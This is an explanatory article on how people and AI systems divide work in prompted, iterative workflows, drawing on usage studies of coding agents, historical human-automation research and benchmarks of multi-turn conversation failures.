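# Who does what when people prompt, check and re-prompt AI

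## What is a prompted, iterative workflow?

In a prompted workflow, a person gives an AI system a request, called a prompt, that states an objective. The system generates a result, and the person checks it and either accepts it or asks again. Such systems are usually built around a large language model, a program that has learned from vast amounts of text and can write prose, computer code and much else. People now work this way to write letters, repair software, analyse survey data and draft contracts.

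A person and an AI share the work. The person describes roughly what they want, and the AI produces it quickly but not always correctly. Who does which part, and whether the person still handles the task as a whole, depends on details that the phrase "using AI" leaves out.

### The loop in six steps

For example, a sales manager at an office furniture company has to give the directors a report on the previous month on the first Monday of each month. She has a spreadsheet of orders and an AI system that accepts files.

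1. Choose an objective. The manager decides that this month's report should explain why sales in the north fell. This is normally the person's step. An AI can suggest topics, but somebody at the company has to want the answer.

2. Specify it. She asks for two pages on October, with sales by region, a comparison with September and one chart. Her specification is everything she tells the AI about what she wants, including what counts as done. The person acts here too, though some systems ask questions back. Where she leaves something out, the AI has to guess, and she has not mentioned refunds.

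3. Generate. The AI reads the spreadsheet, adds up the orders, draws the chart and writes the text. The machine does nearly all of this step.

4. Check. Checking, also called verification, means establishing whether an output is correct and fit for use. The manager compares the October total with the figure from the accounts department and finds it too high. A person normally does this, but a machine test can do some of it: a formula comparing the two totals would have caught the same error.

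5. Re-prompt or repair. It turns out that the AI counted refunded orders as sales. She can explain this and ask for a new version, or correct the numbers herself, so either party may do the fixing. A new prompt sends the work back to step 3.

6. Accept and use. She decides that the third version is good enough, puts her name on it and sends it out. This is the person's step, and the consequences begin here. If the figure for the north is wrong, the directors will ask her about it.

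Real work is less orderly than the list because people often find out what they want by seeing a result they don't want. Halfway through, the manager may see from a draft that losing one customer caused the fall in the north, and then change the objective.

### Names for the parts

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a study of how people work with the company's coding tool Claude Code, bases its analysis on the difference between planning and execution decisions in the loop. A planning decision settles what to do, which approach to take or what counts as done. An execution decision settles how to do it, such as which file to change or which command to run. In the sessions studied, people made most of the planning decisions and the AI made most of the execution decisions.

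Planning and execution decisions are easy to tell apart in theory. Comparing October with September is a planning decision, and picking the spreadsheet column to add up is an execution decision. Whether to include refunds is harder to classify because it changes what the company means by "sales", which the directors might care about a good deal, even though it looks like a detail of the arithmetic.

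Another pair of terms, "augmented" and "automated", distinguishes AI steps that a person checks from those that nobody checks. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) gives an economic model of work as a sequence of steps, with an example close to the sales report. A data scientist defines a business question, fetches the data, builds the analysis, drafts a report and presents the findings. Suppose she asks an AI for the draft, and the AI also fetches the data and runs the analysis. Drafting is an augmented step because she checks the AI's draft before using it. Fetching and analysis are automated steps because their output goes straight into the next step unchecked. Demirer and colleagues call such a run of steps, with a human check only at the end, an AI chain. If she also checked the analysis, that step would be augmented, even if the AI did it no differently.

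The word "agent" has two meanings that are easy to confuse. An AI agent is an AI system with tools that can take a series of actions, such as running code or sending messages, without a new instruction for each. An end-to-end agent is the party that holds the objective from start to finish, puts the parts together, decides when the work is done and bears the consequences. Neither typing the opening prompt nor doing most of the work is enough to make someone or something an end-to-end agent. The sales manager is the end-to-end agent of her report even though the AI wrote most of the sentences.

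### From single replies to long runs of actions

In the chat systems that made this way of working popular, each prompt brought one reply. Weiss (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration*, gives an invented but typical exchange, which he tried out on the AI search service Perplexity. A user asks for help writing a "pattern", a request so vague that the system might reply with a knitting pattern or a guitar scale. The user then explains that a pattern here means a common solution to a recurring problem. This is better, but the system may still give only examples. In a third prompt, the user tells the AI to ask questions until it has enough information to write the pattern. Each prompt moves the work forward a little, and the user reads every reply.

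The person in a chat also had to copy everything between the chat and other programs. When the AI wrote a formula, the manager pasted it into her spreadsheet, and if it produced an error, she copied the message back into the chat and waited for a correction. This was tedious, but because she handled every intermediate product, she had at least a chance to notice something odd.

AI agents changed this by reading files, editing code and running commands themselves. Anthropic analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from roughly 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A typical session had about four turns, each consisting of one prompt from the person and the work that followed. The AI took around ten actions per turn on average, and sometimes more than a hundred, which suggests roughly forty actions in a typical session. It also wrote an average of 2,400 words per turn. Anthropic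 excluded non-interactive use, which it calls a substantial share of activity, so the figures probably understate how much these systems do between human messages.

Claude Code was originally a tool for programmers, but writing and data analysis grew from about 10% to about 20% of its sessions over those seven months, and using it to produce a sales report is now ordinary.

On Monday, the manager might give an agent access to the order database and ask for the October report, with totals that match the accounts. The agent finds the right table, writes a short program and runs it. The program fails because two offices write their dates differently, so the agent fixes that and runs it again. It compares its total with the accounts and finds a gap, which it traces to refunds. It removes the refunds, then draws the chart and writes the text. The agent has generated, checked and repaired its work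 several times before the manager sees the report.

Her own loop still has six steps, but it now contains a second, faster loop that the agent runs alone, and several steps she used to check are now automated. The result may well be better than the one she got by chat, since the agent caught the refunds and she might not have. But the agent also decided how to treat them, and she will not know it made that choice unless its summary mentions it or she asks.

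### An old question

Engineers and psychologists proposed ways to divide work between people and machines long before language models existed, and three of those proposals still shape the discussion.

The oldest of them comes from air traffic control. In *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System*, Fitts, Henneman and colleagues (1951) listed what people do better than machines and what machines do better than people. They judged people better at sensing faint signals, recognising things under changing conditions, improvising, exercising judgment and reasoning from many cases to a new principle. Machines were faster and more powerful, and better at routine work, computation, short-term storage and doing several things at once. Fitts and colleagues warned that nobody could foresee what machines might do later, and much of the human list has dated, since software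 now recognises objects in poor light and will try many solutions to one problem. More relevant to the loop, they concluded that machines should as a rule monitor people, because people grow bored and inattentive when they have little to do. Step 4 usually has people monitor the machine instead.

In 1957 the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider tracked his working hours and found that he spent about 85% of his "thinking" time getting ready to think, on tasks such as searching, calculating and plotting graphs. He once spent several hours making six sets of measurements comparable, then saw the answer in a few seconds. Although he admitted that he had studied only himself, he drew on these findings in *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (Licklider, 1960) to propose a division of labour. People would set the goals, form the hypotheses, choose the criteria and judge the results, while computers did the routine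 work in between. He also wanted computers to help with problems that are hard to think through in advance, using a kind of guided trial and error that is a close forerunner of re-prompting. He expected this division to change eventually. People would set the goals "at least in the early years", and he was willing to concede that machines would do the better thinking in the distant future.

Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at MIT, worked on machines that people direct from a distance, such as undersea vehicles. *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control* (Sheridan, 1984) describes a person giving subgoals to a computer, which tries to achieve them automatically. The supervisor plans, gives the commands, monitors the machine, discovers when it has failed or finished, intervenes if necessary and learns from experience. Apart from the learning, this is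 nearly the same loop as in the sales report. Sheridan already doubted that the human share of the work was fixed. *Forty-five years of man-machine systems* (Sheridan, 2020), whose history of the field stops at 1985, remarks that AI researchers were starting to take on planning too, and that the last human role might be to decide what is good and what is not.

The idea that automation comes in degrees also comes from Sheridan's work. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) set out a scale of ten levels. At the lowest level the human does everything, at the next the computer offers a set of alternatives, and at the highest the computer acts on its own. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) refined the scale in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* by separating four stages of a task: gathering information, analysing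 it, deciding and acting. A designer can then automate one stage heavily and another hardly at all. The manager might let an AI collect all her figures and still make every decision about what goes to the directors herself.

### Autonomy and initiative

Scales of this kind are back in use for AI agents. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) has five levels, each named after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver, observer. An operator directs every action. An approver hears from the agent only when it fails, reaches a risky point or needs permission, and an observer can only watch and press an emergency stop. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting a company's in-house agents by risk, adopts the same roles and calls for stricter controls at the higher levels. The terms are not yet standard, though. *Defining AI Agents* (2026),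 a survey of definitions, includes these roles alongside an older set of levels in which the "consultant" is the AI, not the user.

A single ladder implies that every gain in automation takes some control away from the person, which is a more serious weakness than its labels. In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, Shneiderman (2020) rejected this assumption and argued that designers should aim for high automation and high human control together. The manager's case shows that this is at least possible, because an agent could do all the work on her report and still list each judgment it made, with a way for her to reverse it.

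Weiss also uses two dimensions, but different ones. One is autonomy, the scope of the task that the AI carries out on its own, which he compares to the length of a leash. The other is initiative, whether the AI waits for a person to start it or begins by itself. Together they give four forms of collaboration.

| Form | AI's autonomy | AI's initiative | Work it suits | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
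| Instruction | Low | Low | The know-how is still in the person's head | Structure narrows what the person notices |
| Delegation | High | Low | The task is well understood and self-contained | The person loses touch with the output |
| Assistance | Low | High | Demanding thought mixed with routine chores | The part may no longer fit the whole |
| Co-creation | High | High | The task needs several different perspectives | The person's ownership of the work weakens |

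The manager can produce the sales report in any of these ways. In instruction, she works through it prompt by prompt and discovers, among other things, that she has a rule about refunds. Once she has stated that rule, she can delegate the whole report and look closely at only some of the results. In assistance, she writes the report herself, and an AI in her editor flags a claim that the figures don't support. In co-creation, the AI might suggest, without being asked, making the report about the lost customer, and she accepts or rejects the idea.

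Weiss treats instruction as the starting point for the other three, because people cannot hand over a task they cannot yet describe. People who have delegated a task may also need to return to working prompt by prompt. If the company changes its refund policy, for example, last year's instructions will produce a neat report with the wrong total. Weiss therefore recommends that people check delegated work selectively and take the task back when the output looks wrong.

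Weiss bases these four design categories on argument and examples, and does not measure how often people use each one or how well it works. He also assumes that the user is an expert who can judge what the AI produces, which a new employee handed the same report could not do. He considers only what he calls the centaur model, where the human is in control, and leaves aside the reverse centaur, where the AI drives the work and the person serves it. Initiative alone does not distinguish the two models. If an AI drafts the report unprompted on the first of every month, the manager may still decide whether the directors need it.

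## Who decides what in these workflows today?

In an average Claude Code session, people make about 70% of the planning decisions and about 20% of the execution decisions, according to Anthropic's June 2026 study. This is unusually direct evidence of who decides, since most other records show only what people asked for or how long the AI ran.

Anthropic got the figures by having a language model read each session's transcript and list every meaningful decision. The model classified each decision as planning or execution and credited it to the person or to Claude, which gave each session one percentage for planning and one for execution.

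Suppose the sales manager asks an agent for a comparison with September and a chart, and the agent decides on its own to leave out refunds. If the classifier files all three decisions under planning, she has made two of the three, or 67%. The agent chose the table, fixed the dates and wrote the program, so her share of execution is zero. That makes her a fairly typical user. But the percentage gives equal weight to the refunds and the chart, although only leaving out the refunds changed the total that the directors saw. And if the classifier treated the refunds as a detail of the arithmetic and filed that decision under execution, her planning share would rise to 100%, even though she and the agent had made the same decisions as before.

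Many sessions are too long and complex for people to label reliably, so Anthropic compared the model's labels with automatic records, such as whether any lines of code had changed, and with the labels of a strong reference model, which agreed in the majority of sessions. Because that is a modest standard, a difference as large as that between 70% and 20% can hold even if many sessions were misclassified, but a difference of a few points between two groups of users might not.

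Claude also took more actions per prompt when it made more of the decisions. It took about eight when the person made over 80% of the execution decisions, and about 16 when Claude made over 80% of the planning decisions.

### What expertise changes

Anthropic also had Claude rate how expert each person seemed at the task, on a five-point scale from novice to expert. Claude based the rating on how precisely people framed their directions, what they asked it to verify, and who tended to correct whom. Job titles did not count, so an accountant who has never used Python can rate as an expert if she tells Claude exactly which reconciliation rules a script must enforce and catches a month-end case the script gets wrong.

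| | Novice | More expert users |
|---|---|---|
| Claude's actions per prompt | 5 | 12 (expert) |
| Words of output per prompt | 600 | 3,200 (expert) |
| Sessions with verified success | 15% | 28–33% (intermediate and above) |
| Sessions with at least partial success | 77% | 91–92% (intermediate and above) |
| Troubled sessions that still reached verified success | 4% | 15% (expert) |
| Troubled sessions that the person abandoned | 19% | 5–7% (all other levels) |

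A session counted as a verified success only if the classifier judged that the person achieved what they set out to do and the transcript contained hard evidence of it, such as passing tests or code saved to the project. A session in which Claude explains how an old program works may go well without leaving such evidence, so a 30% rate of verified success does not mean that the other 70% of sessions failed.

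The first two rows of the table overstate the effect of expertise, because experts also bring different tasks. When Anthropic controlled for the kind of work, its value, the month, the person's occupation and the model family, each step up the expertise scale was associated with about 9% more actions and 13% more text. Over four steps, that is roughly 40% more actions and 60% more text, far less than the raw gaps.

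The success rates already allow for most of these differences, but they have another weakness because Claude judged both expertise and success from the same transcript. People who kept having to be corrected looked less expert, so a misunderstanding that made a session go badly could also make the person look like a novice. Some of the link between expertise and success is therefore probably built into the method. Even so, most of the gain in success came between novice and intermediate, which suggests that people need a working grasp of the subject more than deep mastery.

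Occupation made little difference to success in sessions that produced code. People in software jobs reached verified success 34% of the time, and everyone else 29%. For at least partial success, the figures were 89% and 88%. Managers reached verified success slightly more often than software engineers, though perhaps only because they are more likely to tell Claude that it has done what they wanted, which counts as evidence of success. The small gap between occupations makes sense if Claude makes four-fifths of the execution decisions, because people can then get by without knowing how to write the code, provided they know what it should do.

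### How long the AI runs, and who stops it

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) examines when people step in, which the decision shares do not show. It covers Claude Code and traffic from the company's API, the interface through which other firms' software sends requests to Claude.

The median turn in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds, and that hardly changed over the period. The longest one in a thousand turns grew from under 25 minutes in the autumn of 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then became somewhat shorter. The increase was gradual and did not jump when new models came out. Anthropic concluded that better models were not the whole explanation, and that experienced users were probably trusting the tool with more ambitious work.

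*AI Agent Autonomy* (jellyfishresearch) reports a similar pattern among an analytics company's own customers. In sessions up to late April, the median turn lasted one minute, and one in a thousand lasted 94 minutes or more. A long run doesn't always mean the agent is doing useful work. One agent ran for more than three hours because it was waiting for an automated build-and-test process, and another woke every ten minutes to check something and produced nothing. In 83% of the longest turns, the person was active for no more than 30% of the time, compared with 9% of ordinary turns. Part of that difference comes from turn length alone, since a minute of typing takes up half of a two-minute turn but less than 2% of an hour-long one.

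By default, Claude Code asks the person to approve each action. People with fewer than 50 sessions of experience turned this off completely in about 20% of sessions, and people with around 750 did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people who had just started. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving every step in advance to letting the AI work and stepping in when something looks wrong.

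This is plausible, though the figures fit other explanations too. Experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more correction, and some may only now have changed the default setting. An interruption shows that the person was watching, but in the other 91% of turns they may have been reading along and satisfied, or not watching at all.

Claude also stopped on its own to ask for clarification, more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On complex tasks, it stopped to ask more often than people interrupted it. It stopped most often to offer the person a choice between approaches (35% of its stops), and less often to clarify a vague or incomplete request (13%) or to get approval before acting (11%). People interrupted mainly to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%) or because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Only 5% of interruptions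 changed the requirements.

These lists of approaches make the 70% figure harder to interpret. A person who picks the second of three options has made a planning decision and may well be credited with it, but Claude wrote the options, so the person chose only among the approaches it included.

People supervise AI less often when the work is harder. On the API, a person appeared to be involved in 87% of the simplest actions, such as editing a line of code, 67% of the most complex, such as writing a compiler, and 73% of actions overall. These are upper limits, because the classifier sometimes recorded a person's involvement when there was none, although a customer's staff may review the finished work where Anthropic cannot see it. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

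### What Anthropic's staff handed over

In August 2025, Anthropic also surveyed 132 of its own engineers and researchers for *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (December 2025). On average they used Claude in 59% of their work, yet more than half said they could "fully delegate" only 0–20% of it. Some may have taken "fully delegate" to mean that the work needed no checking, and others that it needed only a quick look.

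In interviews with 53 people, the work they described handing to AI was easy to check, self-contained, low-stakes or boring. They tended to keep design work and anything that required taste or knowledge of the organisation. They also kept some very small jobs. One engineer didn't use Claude for tasks that would take less than ten minutes, and another found it quicker to do the work than to explain everything they knew about the team's code.

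People's accounts of which work they kept for themselves were already going out of date. Many said the boundary kept changing, and the usage records support this. Design and planning rose from 1% to 10% of the staff's Claude Code use in six months. Over the same period, the number of actions Claude typically completed before it needed human input rose from about 10 to about 20.

The change has continued since then. Anthropic's February study found that the average number of human interventions per session inside the company fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon et al., 2026) reports that by August 2026, interactive agents there were working six hours for every hour worked by an employee. The survey respondents had Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, which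 newer models have long since overtaken, so their 0–20% is best read as a starting point.

### Chat, agents and scheduled work

Outside coding, the longest-running evidence comes from Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of reports on what people use Claude for. The Index divides conversations into automated and augmented ones, but defines these terms differently from Demirer and colleagues. In the Index, a conversation is automated when the person asks Claude to complete a task with little or no input. Examples include "translate this document" and a request to edit an email followed by a request to make it more casual. If the person then checks the translation line by line, it would be an augmented step in Demirer and colleagues' sense.

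Under that definition, the split on the Claude website has changed little. Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026) gives the augmented share as 57% in January 2025 and 52% in the report published a year later, and PPC Land gives 53% for February 2026. Automation was more common among businesses that connect their own software to Claude through the API. In the Index report of September 2025, Anthropic classed 77% of this use as automated, against about half on the website. The API figure fell sharply by February 2026, but PPC Land attributes the drop to a shift in how workflows are classified, so it is not good evidence that people had taken work back.

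The average for the website can also stay steady while people move to other products. A later Index report from Anthropic, using data from spring 2026, compares Claude Code with two products for general work, the chat and Cowork (an agent for office tasks). Claude rated how much it had been left to decide in each conversation, from 1 (none) to 5 (extreme). Translations and calculations scored low, since the source text or the sum largely determines the answer. Websites, games and presentations scored high.

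For 26 of 31 kinds of output, people left more to the AI in Claude Code than in chat or Cowork. The difference averaged 0.37 points, and about two-thirds of it came from people delegating more of the same tasks. It was clearest for blog posts, which took a median of 13 rounds of back-and-forth in chat or Cowork and a single prompt in Claude Code. A gap remained when Anthropic compared only conversations that used the same model, so the product probably affects how much people delegate more than the model does.

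People who choose Claude Code may already want to delegate, and their single prompt may contain a long brief with an outline and examples. Still, someone who goes through 13 rounds can change the tone, argument or length in each one, while someone who writes one prompt has to settle these in advance or leave them to the AI.

In the chat and Cowork data, people and Claude both did more when the work was more valuable. Conversations about tasks from better-paid occupations had 1.53 times as many turns as those from the worst-paid third, and Claude wrote 1.34 times as much in each turn.

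The 70% average excludes sessions that run with nobody there to answer the AI, which are some of the most heavily delegated work. If the sales manager schedules her report for the first Monday of every month, she makes her planning decisions once. Later runs involve no new human decisions, and the average would exclude them. The human share of decisions across all Claude Code work is therefore probably lower than the published figure, though nobody outside the company can say by how much.

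### OpenAI's records

Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic and concerns its own product. OpenAI's data on Codex, its competing agent, have the same problem. As The Next Web points out, every figure comes from a company with a financial interest in the product. But OpenAI collected its data separately, from different users, so they offer some check on Anthropic's.

*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) compared people with personal accounts, people with company accounts and OpenAI staff in June 2026. It measured output in tokens, the small units of text that a model reads and writes. The last row of the table comes from Buteau's summary of the paper.

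| | Personal accounts | Company accounts | OpenAI staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active users who used Codex | Under 1% | 17.3% | Nearly all |
| Codex's share of all Codex and ChatGPT output | 16.5% | 63.3% | 99.8% |
| Codex users who ran only one session at a time | 64% | 67% | 10.7% |

The first two rows give very different impressions of how common delegation is. Agents write far more than chatbots because they carry out long tasks, so a small number of users can account for much of the output. Most people who prompt AI still do so through chat. At OpenAI, most staff now supervise several agents at once, but they have unlimited use of the product and work alongside the people who make it.

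The gap in AI use between companies is also growing. In OpenAI's *From assistance to execution* (2026), firms in the top 10% of AI use generated 8.3 times as much output per active user as typical firms in June, up from 2.6 times in January. As a result, few businesses are now close to the average for business use.

Many Codex users give it large jobs. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) estimates that 70.2% of individual Codex users made at least one request in May that would take a person more than an hour, and that 25.6% made at least one that would take more than eight hours. A model estimated those times, and OpenAI describes them as directional. The figures don't show how often each user made such requests. They also don't show who planned the work, since a request for eight hours of work can come with ten pages of instructions or a single line.

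Johnston and colleagues conclude that people ask Codex to do work more than they ask it for information or advice, whereas ChatGPT users ask for information or advice in nearly half of their prompts. They summarise other research that points in the same direction. Sarkar used data from an AI-assisted programming platform and found that agents moved developers from typing code towards delegating it. Baumann and colleagues studied real sessions from open-source developers and found that users often corrected the agents, which fits the interruptions in Anthropic's data. In a field experiment by Dillon and colleagues, however, workers received an AI tool for email, meetings and writing, and there was little sign that it changed which tasks they did. Adding an assistant to an existing program seems to change the division of labour very little.

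### After the transcript ends

A transcript can show that the manager accepted the third version of her report, but not whether she read it, rewrote half of it or threw it away, or whether the directors noticed a mistake. When Anthropic introduced an AI tool for interviewing users, it acknowledged that its usage data covered only what happened in conversations with Claude, not what came afterwards.

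For Anthropic's *Working with AI* (November 2026), Nathan Wilmers, Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory conducted 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Claude. They chose the companies for variety, from century-old firms to AI start-ups, and did not aim for a representative sample (Faisal, *AI Isn't Firing People Yet*, 2026). The interviews can therefore show how people and AI split the work in particular offices, but not how common each arrangement is.

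Some of the cases look much like the Claude Code figures. Huxiu's *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录，请甩给你那位沉迷AI提效的老板* (2026), a Chinese account of the study, describes quality inspectors at a chemical plant who built a program to monitor filtration rates. They had no programming experience and learned only from Claude that the language they were using was called Python. They knew what needed measuring but were unaware of the choice of language, which Anthropic's June study lists as an execution decision.

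Somebody has to maintain such a program once it exists, and that responsibility is harder to hand over. The operations director of a large law firm wanted to build a recruitment dashboard with AI but dropped the idea after working out what it would involve. A finished dashboard would have counted as a success in a Claude Code transcript.

In other companies, the person who wrote the prompt left the checking to someone else. Interviewees used the term "Claude grenades" for long AI-written documents, such as seven pages of instructions for the IT team, that heavy users send to colleagues without much thought. The sender spends a few seconds, and the recipient may need more than ten minutes to work out what is being asked. The sender's transcript would show a short, successful session. At another company, the chief investment officer discovered that AI-generated financial forecasts rested on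 outdated assumptions. Choosing those assumptions is a planning decision, and apparently nobody had made it deliberately.

Some employers do not know how work is divided in their own offices. One executive found that employees would not say how much time AI saved them because they wanted to spend the ten hours a week it freed up walking their dogs. They had some reason to keep quiet, since among the uses with a clear benefit, 55% raised the company's output, 19% cut its costs and 7% directly benefited the employees.

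## How do people tell an AI what they want, and what gets lost?

The person's first job in the loop is to specify the work, and a specification is always incomplete. When the sales manager asks for two pages on October, she leaves out things everybody at her company knows, such as that the directors always compare the total with the accounts. She also has preferences she will discover only when a draft goes against them. For example, she may not realise she wants the lost customer on the first page until she sees him on the second. And some criteria don't exist yet. Perhaps nobody at the company has ever decided whether a refund for an October order returned in November reduces October's sales.

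A longer prompt can supply the shared knowledge, if the user remembers that the AI lacks it. It helps much less with the rest, because she can't write down what she doesn't yet know.

A software engineer interviewed for *Compass vs Railway Tracks* (Petridis, Liu and colleagues, 2026) feared that an AI told only to "use a database" would pick Postgres, which is powerful but which he expected to be a nightmare to run. He wanted Firebase because he thought it would be much easier to maintain. Either database would satisfy the prompt, but he expected a human colleague to work out which one he wanted from the nature of the project.

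### Writing for a colleague and for an AI

The engineer was one of 16 professionals who each chose a project that would take months, such as building a note-taking tool or planning a home renovation. Each person spent 20 minutes describing their project to a new human colleague and 20 minutes describing it to an AI that could write code, search the internet and produce documents.

The versions for the AI averaged 346 words, about twice the 175 for colleagues. People told colleagues the goal and why it mattered, often asked them questions, and let them decide how to reach it, which Petridis et al. compare to handing over a compass. When writing for the AI, all 16 people prescribed the outputs in detail, half named the sources it should use, and many set conditions under which it had to stop and report. One designer required a daily briefing and then gave the AI explicit permission to explore,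 which nobody thought a colleague needed.

Everybody had the same 20 minutes for each version, so the study can't show how much extra time the AI version takes, but it does show that it took more effort and caused more worry. Participants tried to foresee ambiguities that they would have left to a colleague, and one researcher found the "finality" of her list of instructions intimidating. The designer compared the work to steering a Mars rover, where a wrong command takes many minutes to show its effect. Participants also gave up some of the help they valued in a colleague, such as deciding which part of a project to build first.

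Nobody ran the specifications, so the extra words show only what these people believed an AI needed. They had models such as Claude 3.7 and GPT-5 in mind, and might trust today's models with less instruction.

### When a better prompt pays off

Whether careful prompting is worth the effort depends on the task. *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (Jahani and colleagues, *Information Systems Research*) tested this with 3,750 people and nearly 37,000 prompts. Each person used one of three image generators without knowing which: DALL-E 2, the newer DALL-E 3, or DALL-E 3 with a language model secretly rewriting the prompts. Some had to copy a target image as closely as possible, and others had to design a logo from a short brief. They had 25 minutes to write at least ten prompts, and the generator did not use earlier prompts when responding to a new one.

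People using DALL-E 3 got better results on both tasks than people using DALL-E 2, and they wrote prompts about 24% longer. To separate the effect of the model from the effect of the prompts, the researchers ran the DALL-E 2 users' prompts through DALL-E 3. Any improvement had to come from the model, because the prompts were the same. The remaining difference from the DALL-E 3 users' results had to come from their prompts.

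In the copying task, the better model raised similarity to the target by 0.0084 and the changed prompts added 0.0079, about half of the total gain. In the logo task, changed prompts accounted for about 7% of the gain, too little to distinguish from zero.

This makes sense, since each detail of an image either matches the target or doesn't, while a brewery can have many good logos. The logo result is also less certain because a language model judged the quality, and the human judges the researchers tried often disagreed with one another.

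The secret rewriting cut the benefit of DALL-E 3 by 58% in the copying task and made no clear difference to the logos. It tended to add details, which is harmless in an open-ended design but a problem when the person is trying to reproduce something exactly. The experiments cover only one upgrade of one kind of AI. If the pattern holds for text, the manager should take more care over a report that has to match the accounts than over a slogan for the summer party.

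### When the request arrives in pieces

People re-prompt to make up for an incomplete first request. A manager might see that a total is wrong, mention refunds and get a better version. But the AI's first misreading stays in the conversation, and the AI may keep building on it.

*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models fail when a user gives instructions piece by piece. The researchers took 600 complete instructions for six kinds of task, including writing code, querying databases and solving maths problems, and split each one into pieces. In one problem, the model must work out how long Jay needs to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and two melt every 15 minutes. In the conversation version, the model first receives only "How long before Jay's ready for the snowball fight?" A simulated user then supplies the numbers,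 at most one piece per message.

Across 15 models and more than 200,000 simulated conversations, scores were on average 39% lower when models got an instruction in pieces over several messages than when they got it all at once. The paper also describes the drop as 25 points, from 90% to 65%, which is a decrease of only 28%, but its scores for each model support the larger figure. The wording of the pieces was not the main cause, since models kept 95% of their original performance when the researchers listed all the pieces in a single message.

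The models became much less consistent but only somewhat less capable. Their scores in the best runs fell by 16%, while the gap between good and bad runs of the same task more than doubled, to about 50 points. Models tended to guess missing details, give a full answer too early and keep relying on that answer after new information had contradicted it. Two messages were enough to cause the problem. Translation was not affected, because a model can translate each new pair of sentences without revising the earlier ones.

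The simulated user always supplied everything in the end, which real people often fail to do, so Laban and colleagues think they probably underestimated the problem. But the simulated user never complained about a wrong answer, which real users do. In *SWE-chat* (2026), by Baumann and colleagues, the most common type of user kept a stable goal and meticulously corrected the agent's output.

### Do newer models still get lost?

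Newer models still do worse when users add to or change their requests during a conversation, though the drop is much smaller in coding. In *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, Tack, Laban and Neville (2026) tested models on conversations in which the user added details, revised them or moved on to a related task. GPT-5.5 solved 99% of the maths problems when it got everything at once and 96% when two details arrived late. After six changes of all three kinds, it solved 80.5%. Moving to a related task reduced performance the most. In web searches, however, two late details alone lowered its score from 65% to 46%. Its coding score fell from 86% to 80% after six changes, a difference of only three tasks out of 50.

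In autumn 2026, Chen, Chen and colleagues reported larger drops in *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*. They cut instructions into pieces much as Laban and colleagues had, and scored only the final answer. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved, first from one complete message and then from a conversation.

| | Code | Maths | Database queries | Tool use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 96 → 93 | 95 → 77 | 94 → 43 | 87 → 41 |
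| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 98 → 95 | 98 → 56 | 93 → 36 | 94 → 38 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 97 → 88 | 95 → 65 | 94 → 42 | 95 → 51 |

None of these is its maker's strongest model. The database scores also look odd, because five of the eight models tested ended up at 42% or 43%, even though some are far more capable than others. The test's design may be limiting their scores. When Tack and colleagues held back two details, GPT-5.5 lost only four points on database queries.

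Chen and colleagues also tested what happens when a user suggests a change and then rejects it. In one example, a user is buying four bags, suggests two instead and then rejects the idea. The suggestion should make no difference to the answer, but accuracy was eight points lower than in conversations without it. Even a harmless clarification lowered accuracy by four points. When a rejected suggestion caused a new error, the rejected content appeared in the answer about 60% of the time. So if the manager asks whether to leave out the chart and then decides to keep it, she should check that the chart is still there.

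Models differ in how well they handle conversations of several turns. In *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro reported an outdated price after several revisions, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 were steadier. In *FronTalk* (2026), a test of building web pages, GPT-4o did better over a conversation than with one full prompt, though some other models did worse. Training can also help. In *Found in Conversation* (2026), Chen, Wu and Leskovec recovered 75–100% of the performance lost in conversation by having models teach themselves to handle it.

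### Starting again, and asking first

The simplest remedy is to ask the AI to consolidate everything it has been told, then paste the result into a new conversation, as Laban and colleagues advise. GPT-4o scored 59% when the instruction arrived in pieces, 77% when a final message in the same conversation repeated everything, and 91% when it got the full list in a new conversation. The earlier messages evidently lower the score even after the person has restated everything.

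Software can do some of this consolidating. In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) put a second program between the user and the model to turn vague messages into explicit instructions, which significantly reduced the losses. They argue that the models can do the tasks and that poor communication causes the failure. That can't be the whole explanation, because when Tack and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 a perfect summary of the current request at every turn, it still did slightly worse than with a single message.

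Summaries only help with what the person has already said, so the AI has to ask to find out what is missing. *AM-Bench* (2026) estimated that getting an answer raised task success by about 15 percentage points when the goal was unclear and 8 when the context was unclear. *LHAW* (2026), which removed details from long tasks, also found that agents recovered more of the lost performance when they could question a simulated user.

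But agents rarely ask, and they often ask about the wrong thing. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer for simulated users who leave some requirements unsaid. On information-finding tasks, only GPT-6 Astra (23.0%) and Claude Opus 5.5 (11.8%) asked a question in more than 5% of cases. Of the 609 questions from all models, 24% concerned something the user had left out, and 53% concerned something the user had already stated. When agents did ask about a missing requirement on the information-finding tasks, they went on to meet it in only 10 of 33 cases (30%), compared with 61% when the original request included it.

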